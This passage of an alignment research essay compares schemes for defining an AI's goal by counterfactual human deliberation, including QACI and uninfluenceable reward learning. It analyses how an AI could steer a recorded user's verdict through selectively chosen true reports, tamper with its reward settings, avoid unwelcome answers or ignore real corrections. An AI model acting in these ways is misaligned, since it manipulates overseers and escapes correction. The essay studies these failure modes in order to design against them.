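Much of this looks like the result of haste, and H has no reason to hurry. A community with a million years to think could notice that minds might be easy to copy, invent better ways of counting them and fix the warehouse problem. It could simulate thousands of possible histories after 2030 to find questions that nobody in 2030 had asked. None of this requires outside information, because f only has to specify what would be good if a given history were the real one.

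A reader of the 2012 thread objected that the simulations mostly never run, since the AI only reasons about them, so the AI's goal "becomes increasingly obsolete" as the future gets stranger. This doesn't quite follow, because the definition fixes what H would learn from a simulation whether or not anyone runs it. The AI's estimate of H's opinions does get worse, though. It can predict H's opinion of torture quite confidently, but it would mostly be guessing what H would think, after a million years of simulated experience, about pausing a digital mind overnight.

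H's community also can't learn by thinking alone which possible world is actual. It could work out what follows from every candidate law of nature, but couldn't run an experiment to find out which law holds. It may also be unwilling to run all the simulations it needs. One commenter pointed out that no moral person would simulate Earth by brute force, because that person would regard the horrors in the simulation as real. Finding out how digital minds suffer could mean making some of them suffer. Another participant thought that people who discovered they were hypothetical might change their views about how much hypothetical people matter.

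That would be one example of values changing during the deliberation. Another reader thought it far too hard for a single person to create a community, keep it productive and stop its values from drifting while keeping his own steady. Recording a team at the start would make that easier, but it wouldn't help with people who don't want to reconsider their views. A reader commenting on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* liked how few assumptions the 2012 design makes about the nature of ethics, but worried that moral views depend heavily on the status games people are playing. Some of those games make people want to freeze their views. If the designers recorded such a person in 2030, H might use the unlimited computer to defend the opinions H already held.

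A long deliberation might also serve the wrong people. Another commenter noted that if the correct morality turned out to be largely selfish, the simulated people could direct the AI to look after them instead of the biological humans outside.

H's community could avoid most of these tasks by returning a very short rule that tells the AI to ask people in the actual world what they want when the time comes, and to do that. The rule wouldn't become outdated, and Christiano later turned to relying on people who deliberate in the actual world, an approach he expected to be safer and easier to build. But those people live with the AI, so it could change what they want, as in Bob's case. The community could add that only wishes free of manipulation count, but it would then need a definition of manipulation that still works in 2040, for techniques nobody had invented when the designers recorded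 H.

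## QACI: one recorded day, asked once or asked again with reports

People who deliberate without any information from after 2030 have to foresee every situation their verdict will apply to. The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, starts just as early but can ask the same person new questions. Tamsin Leake, of the research organisation Orthogonal, proposed it as a way to define an AI's goal entirely in mathematics. The deliberator is one user on one past day, and the goal depends on what she would have written that day if she had found a different question on her computer.

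### How a random file marks the day

On the day itself, a program fills a very large file with random data and shows it to the user. She thinks about it and sends back a file of her own that evening (a later version gives her a week). The program starts the AI only after she replies. Her actual answer hardly matters, because the file she was shown is random. That file is there to identify her computer on that day as "the place where this file appears", which works because the file is so long that the same data are unlikely to occur anywhere else.

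Leake and Persson worked out a formal version. Their definition searches for two programs, f and g. The first splits a complete state of the world into the file and everything else, and the second puts a world back together with a different file in the same place:

f(world) = (random file, everything else)

g(new question, everything else) = altered world

The definition favours short, fast programs, because a long one could "find" the file anywhere by containing a copy of it. The definition then searches the future of the altered world for her answer.

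The fork date is therefore the moment the file appears, and the counterfactual world has to run for only a day or a week. The snapshot includes more than the single person recorded in Christiano's 2012 proposal. The altered world still contains the user's colleagues and the internet, so she can call someone or look up what people knew by then.

One day is short, so Leake chains the answers. The user can reply with a formula that contains another query to herself, with her notes attached. That query starts on the same morning, and she knows about the earlier ones only from her notes. The chain ends when she marks an answer as final. She can also run many queries in parallel, so that if a truck hits her in one, the others continue. Leake lists as unsolved the case where someone launches a dangerous AI during one of these hypothetical queries.

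### What the AI can't change, and what gets locked in

The day defines a function A from questions to answers, where A(q) is what the user would have sent back if the file had contained q. Suppose the day falls in 2030, just before the AI starts. Nothing the AI does in 2040 can change what she knew, whom she trusted or how tired she was that day. As with H in Christiano's proposal, persuading the living user would only give the AI worse evidence about A.

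This protection works only if the definition finds the right day. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* warns that the search could pick out people answering questions anywhere in the world, including in the future. If the definition counted every match, an AI could build a thousand rooms in 2040, each with a copy of the random file and a person who gives the answers the AI wants, and those answers would outnumber the user's. Leake and Persson therefore require the day to fall between two large records of the world, one made before the random file and one made after it but before the AI starts. Their definition also favors the match closest in time.

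In Leake's dialogue explaining QACI, one character objects that people want an AI to serve their values as those values evolve. Another replies that a reasonable user wouldn't lock in her current opinions. Asked what she wants, she would say that people should be able to go on reflecting and choosing for themselves, not that everyone should have to watch the most popular television show of 2023. She does want to lock in her meta-values, her views about how values may change.

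The scheme also locks in her blind spots, her feelings about machines in 2030 and any tendency to give way to confident writers, because A contains them too. If the living user learns from a bad decision in 2035, the user of the recorded day can only read about it, and only if somebody puts it in the file.

### One verdict for all time, or a new one for each decision

The original proposal suggests several ways to use the answers. In one, the first query asks for a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) that represents human values. Each later query improves on the previous answer, and the AI maximises the final result from then on. In another, the AI starts a new chain whenever it makes a decision. The file then includes what the AI has observed so far, and the user says which outcome she would prefer.

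Single verdict: A(fixed question)

Verdict for each decision: A(fixed question + report)

The AI cannot influence the first use. One of Leake's characters worries that the AI would pick a question that scrambled the user's judgement and produced a convenient answer, but is told that the first question can be a constant text, which the AI has no part in writing. The utility function then has to cover digital minds that nobody has met, as the rule f(w) had to in Christiano's proposal.

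If each decision gets a new chain, she doesn't have to foresee the decisions. The file for a decision in 2040 can state that there are 100 million digital minds and that an owner can copy one overnight. Her verdict is then about the problem the AI actually faces, although she still has to absorb ten years of change by reading. A is as fixed as before, so the AI regains influence only through the report, by shaping events or choosing which ones to describe.

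Other versions sit between these two. In Leake and Persson's, the AI takes only one action, which Leake expects would be to build a better AI. The user returns a program that scores possible actions, and the program can consult records of the world that stop before launch. Leake and Persson mention that the AI could instead fetch the records from the internet as it needs them, but Leake thinks security problems probably rule this out. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the user receives a candidate action and one of the AI's hypotheses about the world. Each hypothesis is a program that generates a whole world, so nobody has to summarise it for her. But she then has to find out for herself what matters in an entire universe, which puts her in the same position as the inspectors whom Armstrong's siren worlds could fool.

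### How much influence fits through a report

Suppose the AI always asks the same question on a fixed timetable, and only the report varies. A gives the same answer whenever the file is the same. So if the AI's conduct can lead to N different reports, it can lead to at most N different verdicts. Information theorists call the general result the data-processing inequality:

I(conduct; verdict) ≤ I(conduct; report) ≤ log₂ N bits

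Here I(x; y) is the amount of information that x and y carry about each other. A yes-or-no report carries at most one bit. If the AI also decides when to ask or how to phrase the question, those choices count as part of the report.

The verdict can't depend on the AI more than the reports do. This limits how many different verdicts the AI can bring about, but not how much harm they do, since one bit is enough to decide whether 100 million minds get legal protection.

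Selection alone can use up that bit, even if every statement in the report is true. Suppose there are 20 considerations about protecting digital minds, all true and equally weighty, with 10 for protection and 10 against. The user has time to study five. There are 15,504 ways to choose five from 20, or about 13.9 bits:

| For | Against | Possible selections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 252 | 1.6% |
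| 4 | 1 | 2,100 | 13.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 5,400 | 34.8% |
| 2 | 3 | 5,400 | 34.8% |
| 1 | 4 | 2,100 | 13.5% |
| 0 | 5 | 252 | 1.6% |

If she could read all 20 considerations, she would find a tie. If she reads five and goes with the majority, whoever picks the five decides the result. A picker who wants protection can send five considerations for it and none against. A random draw would give five in favor only 1.6% of the time, so a user who mistakes the selection for a fair sample will think the case for protection is overwhelming.

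A yes-or-no verdict uses only one of the 13.9 bits. The others matter if she drafts a detailed law, because each selection could lead to a different draft. If the order of the five also affects her, there are 1,860,480 possible reports, or about 20.8 bits.

QACI makes the picker's work easier in one respect. An AI that can predict A can test all 15,504 selections on its model of the user and send the one that works best. Someone living in 2040 might become suspicious after repeated one-sided reports, but the user on the recorded day reads each report as if it were the first.

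Whether the AI gains by doing this depends on how the designers score it. If they add up how well it satisfies each verdict over the years, it gains by steering later verdicts towards things that are easy to do. If they score it only on the present verdict, it gains by choosing later reports that won't overturn that verdict. The user could forbid both in an early answer, but she would then have to define a fair report.

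### How far chosen facts move real people

The user in the example is unusually easy to steer because she has no opinion of her own and simply counts. Experiments give a better idea of how much a selection of facts can change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the policy again. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a control group. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, which is 27% more, and did better than models told to use storytelling or moral appeals. Across the different strategies, each extra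 checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

The same study tried a modest version of testing reports on a model of the reader. For each reply, a language model produced at least 12 candidates, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for the open-source models. An AI with an accurate model of one user could search far more thoroughly.

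Some of the claims in these conversations were false, and the models that made the most factual claims tended to be less accurate. But after accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that conversations with more false claims were more persuasive.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this more directly. Their 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a fact-check rated 91% of these theories false. When the researchers told GPT-4o to argue for the theory and allowed it to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they told it to use only accurate arguments, belief still rose by 4.55 points. The effect was smaller partly because the model sometimes refused or ended up arguing against the theory. When it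 did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as when it could lie. About 6% of its claims were still false, but most of the effect seems to have come from true statements that left out their context.

An AI can also persuade without being told to. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had AI models talk people out of conspiracy theories, removing one possible cause of the effect at a time. Telling the model to inform rather than persuade made little difference, and only telling it to avoid facts and arguments weakened the effect substantially. A single message written for the particular person worked about as well as a conversation, which matters for QACI because a report in a file is a message of this kind. Hackenburg and colleagues had found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, but those messages weren't tailored to individual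 readers.

The QACI user is in some ways better placed than these participants, because she has a whole day or more, can check older facts, and knows how the scheme works. That knowledge may not help much. In *Just the Facts*, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't noticeably reduce the AI's effect. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports more success with a warning that language models may present information selectively and emphasise one side.

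She is also at a serious disadvantage because she knows nothing about the years since 2030. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Across all the human persuaders in the first two studies, the AI models led by 7.0 points with listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points with those who knew more.

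An average shift of about ten points can easily settle a question for someone who is undecided, though it won't overturn a firm conviction. A person from 2030 may well be undecided about pausing a digital mind overnight.

### Filtering the reports

**Facts the AI didn't cause.** The designers could admit only facts that would have been the same if the AI had never started. The laws of nature pass this test. If a certain structure in a brain or a chip produces pain, the AI can't change that, although it can influence which experiments people run and therefore which laws they know by 2040. Hardly any other facts about digital minds pass, because the number of minds, their treatment and their complaints all depend partly on what the AI did. The user would therefore learn a lot about what produces pain, but not that there are 100 million digital minds that might feel it.

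Sorting the facts also requires estimating how ten years of history would have gone without the AI. If the AI makes that estimate, it is choosing the facts again. Even a perfect test would leave more facts than she can read in a day, so somebody still has to choose which ones she sees.

**Questions fixed in advance.** Leake's constant first question keeps the AI from setting the topic. The designers could go further and write a questionnaire in 2030 for the AI to answer truthfully in 2040. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow 1,048,576 possible reports, or 20 bits, which is more than the 13.9 bits in the selection example. But the AI has less freedom than in that example, because it can't leave an answer out, and it can only turn a truthful "yes" into a "no" by changing the fact. So the bound in bits can overstate how easily the AI can steer a verdict.

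However, this brings back the mismatch of problems, because people in 2030 can ask only about what they foresee. Adding "What else should we know?" would cover the rest, but whoever answers would again choose what to report. QACI's chains are a better fix, since the user can read the first answers and write the next questions herself. The AI's conduct still affects what she asks about, but only through the answers to her own earlier questions.

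**Fixed formats.** The designers could also fix the order and wording of the report. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 language models three facts in favour of a decision and three against it, and asked for a summary. They then repeated the request with an institutional goal, such as getting more people to sign up. The models rarely dropped the unfavourable facts, and the worst shift in coverage was less than one fact in every ten summaries. But they put favourable facts earlier and used wording that favoured the institution, such as changing a cost of "up to $8,900" to "just $8,900". The study did not measure how the summaries affected readers. A form with a set order and bare figures would remove both distortions if it had room for every fact, but a form with room for only five facts out of 20 would still require some selection.

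Limits on length help too. In the contest with debaters, the AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. Even after coaching, the debaters were 4.1 points behind. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Those debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points, so a short report is safer but can still do harm.

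A form from 2030 also keeps its designers' way of counting minds, which may be out of date by 2040. A digital mind's testimony might tell her the most about what its life is like, but it wouldn't fit in a box on the form.

The report could come from sources the AI doesn't control, such as courts, newspapers and a statistics office. The AI would no longer choose the five considerations, but it would still affect the events these sources describe. Over ten years it would also affect the people who work there, who may use it to draft their articles and judgments. The designers could isolate a statistics office from the AI in 2030, but the more isolated the office was, the less it would know about 2040. Outside sources are also weakest on what happens inside the AI, such as how many digital minds it runs for its own purposes.

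A second source can undo damage as well as prevent it. After GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues had an AI correct the false claims in another conversation. Belief fell by 15.4 points, to below its level before the first conversation. If the first report contains only true statements, there are no false claims to correct, and the second source has to know what the report left out. The correction also has to be in the same file as the first report, because the user won't remember that report when she reads the next one.

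**Opposed reporters.** In the selection example, the designers could let one reporter send five considerations for protection and another send five against. The user would then see a tie, as she would if she read all 20. But she would also see a tie if 15 considerations favoured protection and only five opposed it, because each reporter could still fill a list of five. Heckett (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, considers this kind of problem with a politician who hears two economists argue about the minimum wage, each able to pick examples from many countries. He studies games that let the politician gauge how many examples each economist could choose from.

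An older result shows that adding an opponent isn't enough. In Glazer and Rubinstein's *Debates and Decisions* (2001), a listener must choose between two sides, and each of five equally weighty considerations favours one of them. The right answer is the side that most of the considerations favour. The speakers can't lie, but there is time for only two arguments. If one speaker wins by presenting any two arguments, the listener is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases, those in which exactly two considerations support that speaker.

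The best rule for a single speaker divides the considerations into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} and requires both arguments to come from the same group. A speaker with three considerations on their side must have two in one group, so they always win when they should. The rule makes four mistakes, one for each pair that lets them win when they shouldn't. With two opposed speakers who each present one argument, the best rule makes five mistakes if they speak at the same time and three if one speaks first and the other replies. A single reporter under a good rule can therefore do better than two opposed reporters who don't hear each other. But the user has to know the considerations to divide them into groups, and in 2030 nobody has the list for 2040.

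Experiments with human judges give more support to using opposed reporters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of questions about science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single advocate argued for either the right or the wrong answer, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller gain from debate, from 63.2% to 70.1%, when people judged claims about COVID-19.

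Those questions had known answers, so the researchers could tell whether a judge had improved, but a verdict about how to treat digital minds has no known answer to check it against. The researchers also knew that the two copies were on opposite sides, because they had assigned the sides. In 2040, two reporters built by the same AI might both gain from a verdict that is easy to satisfy, even if they argue fiercely about everything else. A debate between protection and ownership may also leave no one to speak for digital minds that want neither.

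## Reward learning from what people would have said

In QACI, the user always answers on the same day in 2030, so she can learn about 2040 only from a report. Another group of designs needs no report, because the counterfactual world continues until 2040. The people there live through those ten years without the AI, follow their own world's news and change their minds, and the AI's goal depends on what they would say at the end. Their general knowledge is ten years more current than the QACI user's, but it is knowledge of a world without the AI.

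### Three envelopes

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with three instructions that designers might give a new AI about an envelope. The first is to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, which the AI can discover but not change. The second is to maximise whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, so the AI can write its own reward function and put it in. The third is to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour "if we had not turned you on". The AI can still write its own message, but it would learn nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

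The first envelope protects the verdict as well as the third does, but its contents date from before the AI started. The third allows more time: for the AI of 2030, it could be an envelope that people in the forked world would seal in 2040, after ten more years of science and argument.

### What makes a way of learning uninfluenceable

An AI that learns its goal needs a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function R, given the complete history h of its actions and observations. Armstrong and colleagues call the rule uninfluenceable if it gives the same probabilities as first using the history to work out which environment μ the AI is in, then looking up which reward function belongs to that environment.

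P(R | h) = sum over all environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

An environment μ here is a full account of how the world would respond to anything the AI might do. Because the AI's actions don't appear in P(R | μ), they can't change which reward function is right. The AI can still learn which one is right, because its actions can reveal which environment it is in.

If the child's parents always agree, the child's rule of adopting the first answer it hears is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the four combinations of answers are equally likely, the rule is influenceable, although it looks harmless because each parent says "banker" half the time. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, and one who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. For the rule to be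 uninfluenceable, both reward functions would have to belong to that environment with certainty, which is impossible.

This last case does meet a weaker condition, which Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable, because nothing the child does changes the average result. They use chess to show why that isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black, and the AI earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, but the AI now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

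Any rule can become uninfluenceable with the help of a default policy π, a fixed way for the AI to behave:

P(R | μ) = sum over all histories h of P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

The formula applies the original rule to the histories that could have resulted if the AI had followed π in environment μ. With this change, even a rule that let the AI write its own goal is safe, as long as the default policy doesn't write one.

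The default policy can be something other than "do nothing". *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that gives wristbands to concertgoers who are old enough to drink, and later works at the bar serving people with wristbands. If it earns rewards for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. The paper's solution is to reward it for serving people who would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. Checking everyone is a bad way to hand out wristbands, but the robot never has to do it. It estimates what the checks would have shown and gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

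This works well because nobody's age depends on what the robot does that evening, but people's opinions about digital minds depend on whether any exist. The default policy also determines what people in the forked world think about. If the AI's default is to stay off, they may never consider digital minds, and their envelope might contain only a note that the machine doesn't start. If its default is only to ask a fixed list of questions every year, they will at least have considered those questions, but the designers had to think of them in 2030.

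### The child in a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the formula on a small grid. The money is one step north of the child and is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope one step south is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step west, the mother is two steps east, and every turn costs 0.1. A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and treats the two careers as equally likely until then. A counterfactual agent has the default policy of walking straight to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would have said. Both agents learned by trial and error, in 1,000 separate training runs for each setting. The scores of their best policies were:

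| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own goal | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setting, the counterfactual agent already knows what the mother would say and goes straight for the money. The standard agent knows it too, but its rule counts her answer only once the agent hears it, so it takes four extra turns to walk over, hear "banker" and come back.

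When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking. Until it hears that answer, it can assign a 50% chance to money being the right goal, which gives it an expected reward of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Both parents would judge that it had gained nothing and wasted a turn.

In the third setting, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. That saves two turns, but when the parents disagree, the agent ends up with the career the mother would have rejected.

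The score of 2.45 depends on Armstrong and colleagues' stipulation that the counterfactual agent's way of learning is "the correct learning process", which makes the mother right by definition. If the father were right instead, the standard agent would score 5.2 in the third setting, and the counterfactual agent, which walks all the way to the mother, would score only 2.25. The second setting doesn't have this problem, because the parents agree. So the experiments show that the standard agent avoids unwelcome answers and the counterfactual agent doesn't. But they assume that the answer under the default policy is the one worth following, and nothing that happens in the grid could give the mother a reason to change her mind.

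### When events change the mother's mind

Changes of mind cause no difficulty when they come from events that would have happened without the AI. If a flood would have happened either way, the people in the forked world live through it too, and their answers in 2040 take it into account. This is an advantage over a snapshot. The difficulty comes from events that happen only because the AI is running, since the people in the forked world don't live through them.

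Suppose the agent's work has made banking so profitable that the town's doctors have all become bankers. The mother now says "doctor". If the agent had followed its default policy, the town would still have its doctors and she would have said "banker". Suppose also that the agent hasn't talked her into anything, and that this time her actual answer is the right one.

The counterfactual agent takes the money and scores −0.1 by her actual standard. An agent that knew her actual opinion would take the stethoscope and score 0.9, so following the forked world loses 1.0. If her mind changes in the other direction, from "doctor" to "banker", the counterfactual agent takes the stethoscope and scores −0.1 when it could have scored 9.9, a loss of 10.0.

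Now suppose her counterfactual answer, which the agent knows, is equally likely to be either career, and q is the probability that events have changed her mind. The counterfactual agent's expected score is:

(1 − q) × 5.4 + q × (−0.1) = 5.4 − 5.5q

An agent that walks over to the actual mother, asks her and does what she says scores 5.0 on average, which is better than the counterfactual agent whenever q is above about 7.3%. That threshold depends on the rewards in this grid and on the mother being impossible to manipulate, so it isn't an estimate for real AI systems. But in this example, a modest chance of relevant change is enough to cancel the benefit of already knowing the counterfactual answer.

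If the agent had flattered the mother into changing her mind, most people would prefer her earlier opinion, and the agent that obeyed her new opinion would be making the mistake. The formula discards every change of mind that depends on the AI's actions, whether the AI manipulated someone or changed the facts that person was judging.

Carroll and colleagues examine a version that judges each moment by the preferences a person would have had at that moment without the AI. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has the ambition to be a poet above all else, even if it makes him unhappy. He never pursues it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Without the assistant, he would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so the assistant gets him to become one and keeps encouraging him. But once Derek lives as a poet he hates it, and he would score each further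 step at −10. The assistant ignores this because it follows the preferences he would have had without it, when he would never have tried living as a poet. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the scheme forgoes the AI's help in improving people's preferences beyond what they would have reached without it.

### Corrections the AI may ignore

Everitt and colleagues study the same idea in a game about rocks and diamonds. The agent pushes objects into a goal area, where one setting determines whether each rock adds or subtracts a point, and another does the same for diamonds. The game begins with the settings wrong, so rocks earn points and diamonds lose them. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also change the settings by stepping on them. A standard agent sets both to add points and collects everything.

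A counterfactual agent maximises the reward function that would have been in place if it had followed a safe default policy, in this case going to the user and staying there. Once it has explored enough to learn what the user does, it can predict that the settings would have favoured diamonds, so it collects them. It gains nothing by changing the settings, because that doesn't affect what the user would have done.

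The prediction works only if the causal mechanisms behind the reward function are learnable and stable and, as Everitt and colleagues put it, "work the same" in both worlds. The user in the game meets this condition because he responds to a visit in the same way every time. People in 2040 may not meet it. An AI could watch how legislators respond to evidence of suffering and assume that their counterparts in the forked world would respond the same way. But if ten years with the AI have made the actual legislators more impatient or more trusting, the AI will be wrong about their counterparts.

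Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may ignore a real correction, and this can happen in the game too. Suppose the agent digs up a new kind of diamond, and the user discovers that these diamonds are radioactive and changes the settings so that diamonds lose points. Under the default policy, the agent would have stood beside the user all day and nobody would have dug anything up, so the user would have had no reason to change the settings. The agent therefore keeps delivering radioactive diamonds, although it can see that the user has changed the settings.

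Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that a default policy is "not useful" if people are supposed to control the agent in the actual world. For that they propose another method, illustrated with the same robot. About one concertgoer in a hundred, chosen at random, has to show ID to a human member of staff. The robot's reward for serving drinks depends only on those people and on whether their ID is valid. The check happens in the actual world, but the robot can't affect who is checked or what the check finds. This would be harder to arrange for digital minds, because the AI may have shaped the opinions of a randomly chosen panel of citizens in 2040, whereas an ID card shows the same date of birth whoever reads it.

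To fix this, Everitt and colleagues propose letting people replace the agent's whole way of learning. They would design the agent to plan, at every moment, as if its current way of learning were permanent. Such an agent has no reason to prevent or cause a replacement, because its plans never take one into account. If the counterfactual starts causing problems, the user can switch the agent to a simpler process that uses whatever reward function is currently installed. The user could then make it stop collecting radioactive diamonds.

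For the AI of 2030, this would mean that the legislature could override the forked world after learning that digital minds feel pain. But the legislators have lived with the AI for ten years. Although the AI has no motive to influence their decision, it may do so anyway, for example by having made itself so convenient that nobody wants to interfere with it. The AI can therefore affect the verdict, which it could not do under the pure counterfactual. Some loss of this protection seems unavoidable, since Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable".

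### Whether the AI can know what they would have said

Everything so far assumes that the AI can work out what people in the forked world would say. In the grid, this takes a few steps of reasoning, but after ten years of separate history it may be impossible.

The AI might be trying to answer either of two questions. The first is a forecast of what people would probably say in 2040 in a world without this AI. The second is a strict counterfactual about what these people would have said if the AI had never started, given everything that actually happened. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the second task as having to "replay the same world" with only one decision changed. The replay keeps chance events that the AI didn't affect. If rain kept voters at home in 2031 and the AI had nothing to do with the weather, it also rains in the replay.

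The default-policy formula allows both readings, depending on how much luck counts as part of the environment μ. If μ says only that a coin is fair, the formula averages over the possible tosses. If μ also fixes how each toss lands, the tosses the AI sees in the actual world tell it something about the forked one. (Philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about what else a counterfactual should hold fixed.)

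*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal test of how long observations of the actual world remain useful. A Markov decision process is a model in which the current state and the chosen action fix the probability of each possible next state. At each moment, the test compares the next states that were possible in the actual world with those that are possible in the counterfactual one. If the two sets have no state in common (disjoint supports), what actually happened at that moment doesn't change the counterfactual probabilities, and the AI has only the forecast it could have made without observing it.

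The result holds for a popular class of causal models called Gumbel-max models. In these models, every state gets a random bonus, and the next state is the one with the best combination of bonus and probability. An observer who sees which state occurred learns only about the bonuses of states that could have occurred.

Suppose that in 2031 both worlds hold an election between the same two parties. The Reform party has a 50% chance of winning in the actual world and a 40% chance in the forked world, where the AI hasn't affected the economy. Reform wins in the actual world. In a Gumbel-max model with two outcomes, any luck that would have made Reform win in the forked world would also have made it win in the actual one. Given its actual win, the probability that Reform also won in the forked world is therefore 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 80%, twice the original forecast.

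By 2040, the actual legislature is voting on whether to protect digital minds. The forked legislature is voting on how to save the pension system, with a 60% chance that it raises taxes and a 40% chance that it cuts payments. The two votes no longer have any possible outcomes in common. Whatever the result of the actual vote, the AI's estimate of the chance that the forked legislature raises taxes stays at 60%.

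Kazemi and colleagues wanted to find better courses of action that were still tied to what had been observed, for instance to explain how doctors could have treated a particular patient. Requiring an overlap at every step, which they call one-step influence, can keep the alternative history almost identical to the actual one. So they also define k-step influence, which requires only that some path of k steps from the present state and action includes at least one overlap. A larger k lets the alternative stray further, and once k exceeds the length of the record, there is no restriction at all.

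They tried this on three models:

- **Grid.** An agent crossing a 4 × 4 grid had fallen into a dangerous square on the third step of an 11-step record. With k at 6 or less, the best alternative was no improvement, because every path that kept in touch with the record led back to the dangerous square. With k at 7 or more, the agent could reach the goal.
- **Epidemic.** One person in a group of ten was infected, 20 doses of vaccine were available, and nobody used them for the seven steps of the record. Once k was above 2, the results improved steadily as k rose. But only at k = 8, when the record no longer imposed any restriction, could the alternative history start by vaccinating the one infected person and end the epidemic at once.
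- **Sepsis.** The model followed a hospital patient for ten steps. If the patient had died, finding a better outcome required a large k, because the first few treatments mattered most and changing them led far from the record. If the patient had neither died nor gone home, k = 3 was enough to find the best policy.

The restriction can be severe. In the epidemic model, one-step influence left only 8 states out of 19,355.

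The epidemic is the closest of the three to the world without the AI. Vaccinating the first patient removes everything that followed from the infection, just as leaving the AI off in 2030 removes everything that followed from switching it on. We can learn very little from a detailed record of who fell ill, and when, about how the town would have spent those weeks without an outbreak.

### From small models to societies

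Gumbel-max models give every outcome its own independent bonus, but outcomes in a society aren't independent in this way. The same generous public mood might lead legislators to protect digital minds in the actual world and to raise taxes to save pensions in the forked one. If so, the actual vote is evidence about the forked vote even though the two have no outcome in common.

Many causal models can fit the same probabilities but give different counterfactuals. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the lowest and highest answers that any of these models allows. Suppose protection for digital minds had an 80% chance of passing, and it passed. The probability that the forked legislature raised taxes could then be anywhere from 50% to 75%. If protection had only a 20% chance and passed anyway, the range is 0% to 100%.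 The probabilities alone therefore don't determine whether a surprising event reveals a great deal about the forked world or nothing at all.

Lally and colleagues add two assumptions to exclude implausible causal models, such as those in which seeing an outcome makes it less likely in the counterfactual world. Under these assumptions, the chance that Reform won the 2031 election in the forked world is between 40% and 80%, a narrower but still wide range. The Gumbel-max answer of 80% is at the top of that range.

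More data would help only up to a point. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) estimates the unknown probabilities from observed runs. In one grid, the average bounds on how well a better policy would have done were 183 and 398 after 10,000 runs, 241 and 389 after a million, and 249 and 387 with the exact probabilities. Most of the uncertainty remains even when the probabilities are known, because it comes from not knowing the causal model. An AI reconstructing the 2030s would have one run of history to learn from.

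The time until the actual and forked worlds have no possible next state in common also depends on what counts as a state. If a state includes every person's position, this may happen within days of the fork, because people will have caught different trains. If a state includes only which party is in power, the worlds may overlap for decades. The test gives a definite answer only after somebody has chosen how much detail matters. For a verdict on digital minds, the relevant details would include what people have experienced and argued about, and those could diverge fairly early.

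A forecast can still be good, because a real AI would learn the probabilities by watching people, and much of what it learned would apply in both worlds. These models mostly assume that the probabilities are known in advance. As with H in Christiano's 2012 proposal, the AI's forecasts would be weaker on new questions than on familiar ones, since opinions on new questions may depend on which arguments happened to become popular. Renewing the fork at each question would give the worlds less time to diverge.

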